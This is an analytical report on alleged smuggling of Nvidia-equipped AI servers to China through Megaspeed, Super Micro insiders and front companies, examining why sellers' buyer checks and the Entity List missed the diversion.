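Super Micro had placed the hold on Megaspeed by name, so a Japanese company with a clean record would be screened as a new customer. An ordinary check would not link that company to Megaspeed. Three men knew of the connection and had evidence of it on their phones, and one of them sat on Super Micro's board.

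The seller still had one good chance of noticing something. A thousand eight-chip servers draw at least 10 megawatts, which is the point at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny of a data center. A company that was buying for someone else would have had trouble showing where it planned to plug them in. (Liaw's alleged request was for an order, which is not the same as a delivery, so these servers shouldn't be added to the $2.5 billion.)

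### The sales to Company-1

The $2.5 billion relates to a buyer that prosecutors call Company-1 and describe only as based in Southeast Asia. According to the March charges, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at Company-1 to place the orders. The paperwork named Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

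Company-1 bought the $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors don't say that all of them reached China. Their firmest allegation is that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025. At the $300,000 per server assumed for Example Cloud's order, that would be about 1,700 servers. Companies had been due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, which may explain the hurry.

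At the same assumed price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers. They would draw some 83 megawatts:

**$2.5 billion ÷ $300,000 ≈ 8,300 servers × 10 kilowatts ≈ 83 megawatts**

That is the load of a large data center campus, even before cooling. A buyer that really was the end user would have had long-term contracts for power and space, and probably a landlord willing to discuss them.

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, working with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, and helping to produce false leases that made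 it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space.

The leases show why it may not be enough to hold a shipment until a signed lease arrives, as suggested for Example Cloud. If the lease comes from the buyer, or from a colleague who wants the sale to go through, it comes from an interested party. The compliance officer would have to find the landlord independently and confirm the lease with them.

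BIS also advises that responsible senior officials, rather than salespeople, should evaluate red flags. Liaw was about as senior as anyone at Super Micro. If the allegations are true, the compliance staff were trying to protect the company from one of the people they would normally have reported to, and they could not have learned this by researching Company-1. A better safeguard would be to bar anyone in sales, however senior, from lifting a hold or choosing an auditor.

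### Nvidia's "no sell" decision

In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an on-site end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

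The joint statement gives these dates but doesn't explain Nvidia's decision. Forlini (2026), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*, reports that Huang explained the decision to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He testified that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect some boxes during a site visit and seemed not to want them examined. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put the company on the list.

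This explanation is plausible but second-hand. Jensen Huang said he had learned the reason only that week, and at a closed hearing two days earlier he apparently couldn't give one. He also dated the decision to July 2025, a month later than the government does. The government's request for records had arrived in May, so Nvidia's lawyers may have been reconsidering Megaspeed anyway when the boxes stayed shut. The committee's chairman has asked Nvidia for its compliance reports, emails and board notes on Megaspeed, which should establish the order of events.

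Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, was spun off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted. Screening that checks only the company placing an order can miss corporate ties like these.

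If his account of the visit is right, the staff found nothing missing but couldn't finish the check, and Nvidia sensibly treated that as a reason to stop selling. BIS has been less consistent. Its inspector general found buyers who were still not on the watch list after failed visits.

But Nvidia doesn't typically sell directly to companies like Megaspeed, so a "no sell" decision works only to the extent that Nvidia can get server makers to follow it. Super Micro had already blocked Megaspeed by then. In July 2025, according to Inquisitr's account of the indictment, Liaw texted Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia-equipped servers and urged him to order 256 quickly. Shao's companies had other names, so neither Nvidia's nor Super Micro's block on Megaspeed would have caught such an order.

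Jensen Huang told the senators that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happens with its "customer's customer's customer". That describes the alleged Shao orders quite well, but it explains Megaspeed less well, since Nvidia was close enough to the company to send its own staff to look at the boxes.

### The August count and the December inspection

Super Micro audited Company-1's purchases in August 2025 and counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had staged thousands of "dummy" servers, or nonworking replicas, where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. The March announcement included photographs of some of the dummies in a warehouse Company-1 had rented.

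Even if all 2,107 servers counted had been real, they would have left much of Company-1's buying unexplained. At $300,000 each, they would be worth about $630 million, and at double that price about $1.26 billion. Company-1 bought roughly $2.5 billion worth, although some of that may have come after August.

Keeping the servers in a warehouse was itself suspicious, because an AI server earns money only while it is running and loses value each time Nvidia releases a faster chip. A cloud company might store some servers for a few weeks while it waits for a building to be ready, but one that keeps thousands in boxes is either very badly run or not really a cloud company. If the auditors had asked to see the machines running, the replicas would not have fooled them.

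Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again when the Commerce Department checked Company-1's purchases in December 2025. Prosecutors say that before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked dummies at a warehouse, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the units back in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. In the March announcement, prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection but don't give the inspection's result.

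The officials were therefore going to inspect much the same display as the company's auditors had in August, even though they had come to make an independent check. A second inspection adds little if the buyer chooses the place, has time to prepare, and knows that the visitors will read stickers.

### From private refusals to the Entity List

BIS announced in late November 2026 that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, with publication on 25 November. That was 17 months after Nvidia's decision and the check in Singapore. A careful exporter that searched the government lists in the meantime would not have found Megaspeed, which was still absent on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

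Such a delay can be justified, because investigators may not want to alert suspects and a public listing needs the agreement of several departments. The first reason is weak for Megaspeed, since federal agents had interviewed its chief executive in June 2025, but stronger for Liaw and Shao, who may not have known that anyone was reading their messages. During those 17 months, though, other server makers had to decide whether to sell to Megaspeed, and each had to find out for itself what Super Micro, Nvidia and BIS already suspected.

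The seven companies are in three countries:

| Country | Companies added to the Entity List |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd.; Swiftdata Pte. Ltd.; Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited |
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd.; Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd; PT Megaspeed International |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. |

Exporters now need a licence to send the listed companies anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will presume it should refuse. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. That is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the rule contains no finding that any of them diverted a chip.

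The list is useful mainly because it puts these names together. Under the name-matching formula given earlier, "Swiftdata" has a similarity of 0% to "Megaspeed", so software that compares spellings would not have connected them. No one would guess from Apex's name that it belongs to Alibaba, either. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies the parent, but the rule doesn't. A seller that searches by country could also miss PT Megaspeed International, because BIS lists it in Malaysia even though "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.

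The listing applies to these seven companies and generally not to others they own, because BIS has suspended the affiliates rule until January 2027. It also doesn't extend to companies that their former executives join. The Information's *How SoftBank Quietly Flipped a Megaspeed-Linked Data Center Firm* reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped lead SkyVault AI, a young data center company whose American entity the Japanese investor SoftBank bought in 2026. Changing jobs is legal, and SkyVault isn't one of the seven. But a seller might reasonably want to know about such a connection, and the list doesn't show it.

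Within a day, Malaysia urged data center operators to cut their links with all seven companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. Operators had rented, or might have rented, space to some of these companies, and until then they had no official warning to act on.

### What the companies say

Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, and says that verifiable evidence doesn't support the press reports about it. It had no immediate comment on the December indictment.

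Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in March that they had deceived the company as well, and that it had cut ties with them. Its independent directors have begun an investigation that also covers the wider compliance programme. The holds on Megaspeed and Company-1 partly support the company's account, since a firm that wanted the sales regardless of the risks wouldn't have imposed them. But BIS can treat an employee's knowledge as the firm's own, and Liaw was a director. The directors will have to explain why a sales executive could get a compliance hold lifted, if that is what happened.

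Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted advanced chips subject to US restrictions, and that it will pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation. The denial could be true even if Alibaba used many chips in Megaspeed's data centers, because renting chips isn't the same as diverting them.

Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government and its policy is to comply with the law. Jensen Huang told Congress that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, though he acknowledged that smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export control violations.

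Nvidia's position on Megaspeed and the indictment could both be right, though they appear to conflict. Nvidia has said it located substantially all of the Megaspeed chips it had earlier failed to find, but it could have counted only the chips it knew Megaspeed had bought. If Shao bought servers for Megaspeed through his own companies or a Japanese one, the seller's records would list them under those companies' names. An inspector could then find every machine listed under Megaspeed without learning that the others existed.

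### What each check found and what it missed

The table takes the checks in date order. Apart from what Sun has admitted, the links in the server case are still allegations.

| Check | What it returned | Link it did not examine | How that link came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's approval of Company-1's orders, 2024 to 2025 | Company-1 accepted as end user, with some holds along the way | The brokers and their customers in China | Encrypted messages described in the March 2026 charges |
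| Super Micro's review of Megaspeed, February 2025 | A hold on Megaspeed | Shao's companies, and a Japanese company that could order in its own name | Text messages in the December 2026 indictment |
| Nvidia's visit to Megaspeed, by mid-2025 | Boxes that staff could not open, then a "no sell" decision | Other companies that might buy for Megaspeed from server makers | The December 2026 indictment |
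| BIS and Singaporean officials' check at Megaspeed, June 2025 | No published finding; a criminal investigation followed | Apex's deposits and capacity agreements, as far as the joint statement shows | The November 2026 listing of Apex, and internal records that Reuters reviewed |
| Super Micro's audit of Company-1, August 2025 | A count of 2,107 servers | The logistics firm that allegedly repacked the real servers for China | The March 2026 charges |
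| Commerce Department inspection of Company-1's purchases, December 2025 | No result in the March 2026 announcement | Sun and another broker, who allegedly prepared the dummies | Surveillance camera footage |
| Any seller's search of the Entity List before late November 2026 | No match for Megaspeed | The ties among the seven companies | The Commerce inquiry that began in 2024 |

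## Front companies in other prosecutions

Super Micro's compliance staff were allegedly working against one of the company's own directors. Most other chip-smuggling prosecutions describe a simpler deception, in which a small company lies to a seller about who will use the chips. The table lists seven of these cases, including one in Georgia where the sale fell through.

| Case | Declared buyer or end user | Hardware and value | Declared destination | Position |
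|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa, Florida | Janford Realtor, in name a property company | 400 A100 chips exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200 chips stopped; over $3.89 million received from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Houston, Texas | Hao Global, buying for a US end user and then for a Thai AI company | Over 7,000 H100 and H200 chips; about $160 million | United States, then Thailand | Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men pleaded not guilty |
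| Los Angeles, California | Shipping and freight-forwarding companies | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged in August 2025; one apparently sentenced in June 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Unclear | Servers worth over $300 million | Malaysia | Owner arrested; case dates from October 2026 |
| Georgia | Two Thai companies, one after the other | 750 servers for about $170 million, then 500 more; neither sale completed | Thailand | Three people charged in March 2026 |
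| Keelung, Taiwan | Unclear | 130 B300 servers | Unclear | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| Singapore | Companies in Singapore | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore | Three men charged in February 2025 |

### Buyers with no plausible need

Janford Realtor never took part in a property transaction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that two of the four defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned the company and used it as a front from September 2023. Citing the indictment, Fortune (2025) reports that the defendants first found buyers in China who wanted Nvidia chips, then placed orders through Janford and a second American company.

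Two shipments totaling 400 A100s allegedly reached China by January 2025, and investigators stopped two more. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's affidavit from the Houston case, values 85 A100s at about $663,000. At that price, the 400 would be worth about $3.1 million, roughly the amount that prosecutors say came from China.

FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* quotes the US attorney asking "What in heaven's name, is a realty company from Tampa doing" with chips for Malaysia and Thailand. Any seller could have asked the same question after seeing Janford's name. But prosecutors say the seller was Brian Raymond, one of the four people charged, whose Alabama electronics company supplied the chips. If they are right, he had no reason to ask. Whoever sold the chips to Raymond would have seen an electronics company in Alabama, which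 is a normal sort of buyer.

The Los Angeles case has a similar gap. ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, started shortly after the chip controls began, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. It made at least 21 shipments to shipping and forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. BIS treats such consignees as a red flag, but its guidance relied on the exporter to notice them, and the exporter was ALX, the accused company.

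An American supplier selling to ALX would have been making a domestic sale, and ALX being new was only weak evidence against it. The payments were much better evidence, because the consignees never paid ALX for the goods. Companies in Hong Kong and China did, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. ALX's bank could see who was paying, but would have needed the shipping papers to see that the goods were going to someone else.

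One of the two people charged has apparently been convicted. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national pleaded guilty in Los Angeles on 16 January 2026, also over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of a year and a day that June.

### False end users

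In the Houston case, the seller was Lenovo, one of the world's largest computer makers. Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had received more than $50 million from China. The case's $160 million total includes attempted exports, and Fox puts Hao Global's actual purchases at $60 million or more.

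The Wire China describes two orders from the court papers. In one, in October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 baseboards (circuit boards that hold up to eight AI chips and go inside a server) for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the goods in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

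For the second order, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, worth $55.6 million, and named a Thai AI company as the end user. BIS agents detained the first part of that order in Atlanta in February. But Fox writes that on 14 March Hao Global was again arranging to collect chips from the seller's distribution center. BIS may have had good reasons not to disclose the detention while it investigated, but a seller that didn't know about it would have had no new reason to stop.

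Lenovo calls this "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court papers don't suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald asked in The Wire China whether it should have done better due diligence, and there are things a seller can check about I.T. buyers of this size. The US attorney said Hao Global "had virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Audited accounts would probably have raised the question of how it could afford a $10.8 million order. Once built into servers, the 300 baseboards in the second order would have drawn about 3 megawatts, so Lenovo could have asked where the Thai company's data center was and called the landlord.

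The deposit would have looked normal to Lenovo, because it came from the company that had placed the order. Only someone who could see Hao Global's bank account would have known that the same sum had arrived from Hong Kong two days earlier.

In the Georgia case, a similar story about a Thai end user failed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company in October 2023, purportedly for a Thai company, and signed a certificate that they weren't going to China. He paid over $20 million towards the order in January 2024. When he asked the seller to copy two associates into an email about the compliance review, the seller replied that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the list and noted that one associate's company was based in China. The chip manufacturer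 then tried to verify the Thai end user but couldn't, and the sale never went through.

The checks that worked here were ordinary. Someone read the names on an email, and someone else tried to contact the end user independently of the buyer. The documents alone would have been less useful, judging by a group chat from June 2023. When one defendant said sellers wanted more details about the company, its customers and its revenue, English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier.

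English tried the same seller again in April 2024, this time seeking 500 servers for a second Thai company. That order failed too. A seller that searched its own files for his name would have found the first attempt, even if it knew nothing about the second company.

In Singapore, making a false statement to a supplier can itself be a crime. Three men charged there in February 2025 allegedly misled server suppliers about where the goods would end up. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the following month that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips, and that investigators didn't yet know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Because the charge is fraud, prosecutors don't have to trace the servers to China or prove a breach of American export law. They do need evidence of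 what the buyers told the suppliers, so sellers have good reason to get such statements in writing.

### The relabelled chips in New Jersey

After BIS stopped the Atlanta shipment, Hsu switched to a group of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors say workers there covered Nvidia's labels with ones for "Sandkyan", a brand that apparently doesn't exist, and that the export papers described the chips as adapters. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), an affidavit by another BIS agent, alleges that Fanyue Gong hired and directed the workers. One worker told agents he had learned from online videos that such chips couldn't go to China, and suspected the job "was not a good thing".

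In May 2025 agents learned of pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and interviewed a representative of the logistics company storing them. The agents detained chips and servers worth about $30.3 million. The people expecting the goods thought an undercover agent had stolen them. They sent a team to check the boxes, then paid the agent $1 million to get the goods back. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly organised the team. Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty.

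Some of the goods in the warehouse hadn't come through Hsu. Agents found papers from a Massachusetts retailer, and an invoice that listed an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s and Australia as their destination. Each seller would have had a file on its own customer, with no sign that its goods would end up in the same warehouse as another seller's.

Even a small shipment can involve many companies. Fox describes a separate batch of 85 A100s that a Singapore company bought from the Massachusetts retailer and shipped under the name of a Colorado company, using the address of Yuan's company in Virginia. A packing slip then listed a German company as the recipient. After agents visited the warehouse holding the chips, the papers changed to show a company in Taipei.

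No check of the German company's own accounts would have shown its link to earlier shipments. An employee of a Shenzhen technology company had registered the company with his Chinese passport, and he was also the contact for another Colorado company that had exported "adapters" to Canada. When agents went to that Colorado company's address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

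Fox also quotes a document that one alleged conspirator shared while the group was deciding what to tell BIS. It describes one of the Colorado companies as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS", and suggests "building a simple company website" as cover. Whoever wrote it was apparently more worried about bank transfer records, which could lead investigators to the Singapore company, and about contracts that didn't exist yet. This is only one group's view, but it supports giving a buyer's website little weight.

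### Real users that resell, and insiders

A company that runs some of its servers and resells the rest is harder to catch before delivery. Its data center, power contract and customers are all genuine, and it may not decide to resell until later. A careful screener would approve it, and the evidence available at the time would justify that decision.

The Keelung case might be of this kind. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors there allege 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China. If the buyer was using the other 56, a visitor might have seen a busy server hall and left satisfied. If officials stopped the 56 on their way to China, the buyer was an ordinary front. An inspector working from sales records could have detected either arrangement by visiting after the 74 had left. With 74 servers gone, there was only about a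 1% chance that five servers picked at random from those records would all be present.

The Earthmade case is also hard to classify. Dennis reports that, according to the charges, Greg Lui's company shipped servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then on to China, and $176 million moved through wire payments. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* puts the value of the servers above $300 million. At the $300,000 per server assumed earlier, that is about 1,000 servers, which would need around 10 megawatts. If one company in Malaysia claimed to be using them all, a supplier could have asked where they were installed, but if several working data centers bought and resold them, each might have had a convincing answer.

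Screening buyers is less effective if people at the seller are helping to divert the chips. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that two senior people at Super Micro conspired with a broker to divert its servers to China. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that Raymond supplied the chips through his own company. A bigger company can keep such people out of the decision to approve a buyer, but a small supplier may have nobody else to make that decision, so the company that sells to it has to do the check.

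A careful check of one company could therefore have caught Janford if an honest seller had made it, and could probably have caught Hao Global. Such a check did catch the Thai buyer in Georgia. It would have been much less effective for the 85 A100s, where the evidence was spread across several companies, or for a real data center that later resold its servers.

### Delays and excluded evidence

A policy change complicated the Houston prosecution. President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China on the same day in December 2025 that prosecutors announced the case, and many of the smuggled chips were H200s. Defence lawyers asked for more information about the president's deliberations. The judge, Kenneth Hoyt, at first ordered the Justice Department to produce White House communications and indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s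 China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. He withdrew the demand on 15 June 2026 in an order that also delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

In another ruling, a court excluded key evidence, according to EconoTimes, which lists the ruling among the outcomes of five Justice Department prosecutions but doesn't say which case it came from. This differs from the Houston dispute, which concerned documents the defence wanted to see. Courts can exclude accurate evidence because of how investigators obtained it, so a prosecution that fails for this reason wouldn't show that the chips stayed where the buyer said or that the seller was right to approve the order.

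### Why court cases can't give a success rate

All these cases are public because someone found them. An anonymous tip started the Singapore investigation, and in Los Angeles agents compared export records with business records before they searched the defendants' phones. The number of cases that investigators find depends on how good they are as well as on how good the screening is:

**cases found = front companies × share that pass screening × share of those that investigators find**

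Suppose 100 front companies place orders. If sellers turn away 80 and investigators find half of the other 20, there will be ten prosecutions. If sellers turn away only 20 and investigators find one in eight of the other 80, there will also be ten. Screening stops four times as many front companies in the first case, but the number of prosecutions is the same.

Telling these situations apart would require knowing how many orders sellers refuse, which they rarely publish. The refusal in Georgia became public only because prosecutors brought charges two years later. Even a complete count would need careful interpretation, since sellers also turn away honest buyers.

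The cases that investigators find are probably cruder than the ones they miss. Once someone looks, it is easy to spot a property company exporting chips as a front, or a made-up brand on an Nvidia board. A real data center that resells a tenth of its servers is harder to detect. The prosecutions may make buyer screening look more useful than it is, because many of them involve lies that a phone call could have exposed.

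Dennis counts roughly $974 million in four American cases, but that figure combines the value of servers that allegedly reached China with attempted exports and, in the Tampa case, wire payments.

Some cases that investigators found may never have reached court. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports a source's claim that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce", and that the department's own investigators turned to the FBI as a result.

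## Why the checks stop at the buyer

Super Micro put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, but prosecutors allege that its co-founder then helped other companies order servers on Megaspeed's behalf. A seller that distrusts one buyer has good reason to look for others connected with it, but the court cases contain few examples of sellers doing so. The law, missing information, slow government lists and commercial pressure each partly explain why, and each fits some cases much better than others.

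### A legal duty for each sale

Export law deals with transactions, so a seller's duty to inquire comes from red flags in a particular sale. According to Mayer Brown (2025), ignoring a red flag may be evidence that a seller had "reason to know" of a violation. But BIS's published flags don't include a link between two unlisted customers, so a seller that never looks for such links hasn't ignored a published flag.

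Still, the guidance may require more than sellers assume. It covers suspicious information "that comes to your firm", which can include more than the papers for one order. Suppose a server maker gets orders from two new customers with the same director, and a different employee handles each file. BIS can impute both employees' knowledge to the company, so it could argue that the company already had the information it needed to notice the link. BIS couldn't argue this if the two orders went to different server makers, because neither company would have both files.

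BIS's private warnings have the same limit. JD Supra explains that in a "red flag" letter, BIS tells a seller that one of its customers may have illegally re-exported the same type of item the seller had supplied before. BIS can also send an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular chip models, according to Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers* (2026). BIS sends these letters only to particular companies, so a letter to Super Micro about Megaspeed wouldn't have warned other server makers. It also might not have mentioned the Japanese company that Liaw allegedly wanted to use.

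The ownership tests for exports also don't cover sales within the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. Chinese ownership doesn't make the sales illegal, but the seller would break the law if it knew that the buyers were going to export the chips without a required licence.

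BIS's expectations seem to be rising. ThinkSet, a magazine published by the consultancy BRG, writes that until recently companies might have thought routine screening was enough, especially if they sold through several layers of resellers. In its view, BIS now applies the full legal definition of knowledge, which includes inferences from circumstantial evidence. A director who appears in two customers' files is circumstantial evidence. Under this definition, a seller can also be liable for a sale it honestly thought was fine. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them. But a seller can be aware that diversion is highly probable without being convinced of it.

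The law may not require sellers to look beyond the buyer, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. When Super Micro placed its hold on Megaspeed, it could also have searched its other orders for Megaspeed's directors, addresses and investors.

### What each seller can see

A server maker can see its own orders, but not what the same buyer orders from a competitor or who buys from its resellers. An invoice also reveals little about where the goods go. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) points out that Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2025 show $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, billed to customers in Singapore, but less than 2% shipped there. More than $21 billion of goods therefore went somewhere other than the country on the invoice.

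Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is legal and common. But because so many legitimate orders are billed in one country and shipped to another, an illegitimate one doesn't stand out. Nvidia now reports revenue by customers' headquarters location, but still acknowledges in its latest annual report that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere.

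The government can see many sellers' records, but the law limits what it can pass on. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind today's export controls, requires the Commerce Department to withhold information from licence applications, company reports and investigations from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This protects honest companies, whose orders could reveal their plans to competitors, but it also makes it harder for BIS to tell every server maker about a buyer it only suspects.

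Officials have been willing to disclose some details. In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) wrote that they don't typically comment on ongoing investigations, but that doing so was in the public interest. They disclosed the visit to Megaspeed and Nvidia's decision to stop selling to it. Both had happened 17 months earlier, and the departments were responding to press attention rather than warning sellers.

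Section 1761(h) restricts the government, so it didn't stop Super Micro from telling other sellers about its hold. Competition law is the more likely reason for a seller to keep quiet. If two server makers tell each other what their customers are ordering, they risk being accused of coordinating prices or dividing up the market. An agreement not to supply a certain company could look like an illegal boycott. A warning meant to prevent smuggling would probably be defensible, but a seller's lawyers may not want to take the risk. The buyer could also sue if the seller's suspicion turned out to be wrong.

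These worries should matter less between Super Micro and Nvidia, which are mainly supplier and customer rather than competitors. Yet Nvidia didn't block Megaspeed until four months after Super Micro did. It isn't publicly known whether Super Micro had told Nvidia about its decision.

Missing information is a good explanation for the New Jersey warehouse, where goods from several unconnected sellers ended up. It doesn't explain the repeat order in Georgia well, because the seller's own files already contained the name of the man placing it. It only partly explains the alleged orders for Megaspeed, because one of Super Micro's directors allegedly knew who the real buyer was.

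Huang also told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. The claim is convenient for Nvidia because it spreads the blame, but it is hard to dispute when the evidence is in several companies' files.

### New companies and slow lists

BIS puts companies on the Entity List after officials have learned something about them, so a seller who searches the list learns little about a company that didn't exist last year. Singapore's company registry, ACRA, charges S$315 (about US$240) to register a company. It usually approves an application soon after payment, but can take up to two months if another agency has to review it. A foreign owner also needs a local director and a filing agent, who typically cost a few thousand dollars a year.

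Listing a company takes much longer than registering one. *Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce* (Barber, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and added it to the list on 23 November 2026. That took between about 23 and 35 months, depending on when the investigation began. Megaspeed is only one case and may have been unusually complicated, but even a listing that took a tenth of the time would take longer than most registrations.

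Some of the delay may be the department's fault, if the insiders who spoke to CBS News are right that its leaders impeded smuggling cases. Barber points out that senators can ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the delay when he appears before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

Faster listing would help most against front companies that keep buying for a long time. Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, an average of at least $100 million a month. If BIS could list a similar buyer one month after a suspicious site visit, instead of the 17 months it took with Megaspeed, the listing would come 16 months sooner. If the buyer would otherwise have kept buying at Company-1's average rate, that would keep over $1.6 billion of servers from it.

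Example Cloud, the invented front company in Kuala Lumpur, needed to pass screening only once to get $19.2 million of servers. Even if BIS had listed the company the day after delivery, the servers would already have been gone. The people behind it could then have used another company with no history. To catch the new company, a seller would have to compare it with Example Cloud on something other than its name.

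### Who earns from the sale and who pays for the check

A seller pays its staff to investigate a buyer, and if they find a problem it also loses the sale. The main financial reason to investigate is the risk of a penalty. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, or roughly $375,000 if that is more. Suppose a seller compares the maximum fine with its profit on a large sale to a front company. On average, it loses money by selling only if its chance of being fined is higher than:

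**break-even chance of a fine = profit margin ÷ 2**

If BIS imposes the maximum fine of twice the transaction's value, a server maker with a 10% margin breaks even at a 5% chance of being fined. For a chip designer with a 70% margin, the figure is 35%. Both figures are higher if the fine is smaller. Morgan Lewis mentions a bill in Congress that would quadruple maximum fines. If that applied to the limit used here, the break-even chances would fall to about 1% and 9%.

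Large sellers probably haven't faced even a 5% chance of being penalized so far. The Departments of Commerce and Justice counted seventeen defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Super Micro, Lenovo and Nvidia weren't among the defendants in the cases over their products. The departments also reported an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties across all export control cases, compared with the Biden administration, so the risk may be rising.

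Besides being fined, a company that makes a bad sale can lose its export privileges, and its employees can go to prison. Nvidia hasn't been fined over Megaspeed, but it has had to delay its financial report, and its chief executive has had to testify to Congress. For a company of its size, the loss of trust could easily cost more than a fine.

Refusing a buyer also costs the seller less when AI chips are scarce, because the seller can offer the same servers to the next customer in the queue. But the salesperson who brought in the refused customer may still lose a commission. This fits the allegations against Super Micro's staff quite well. Liaw ran business development, and the U.S. Department of Justice describes Chang as a sales manager. A US attorney alleges in the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that the purpose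 was "to drive sales and generate revenues".

Caro argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion and that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". That month, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed.

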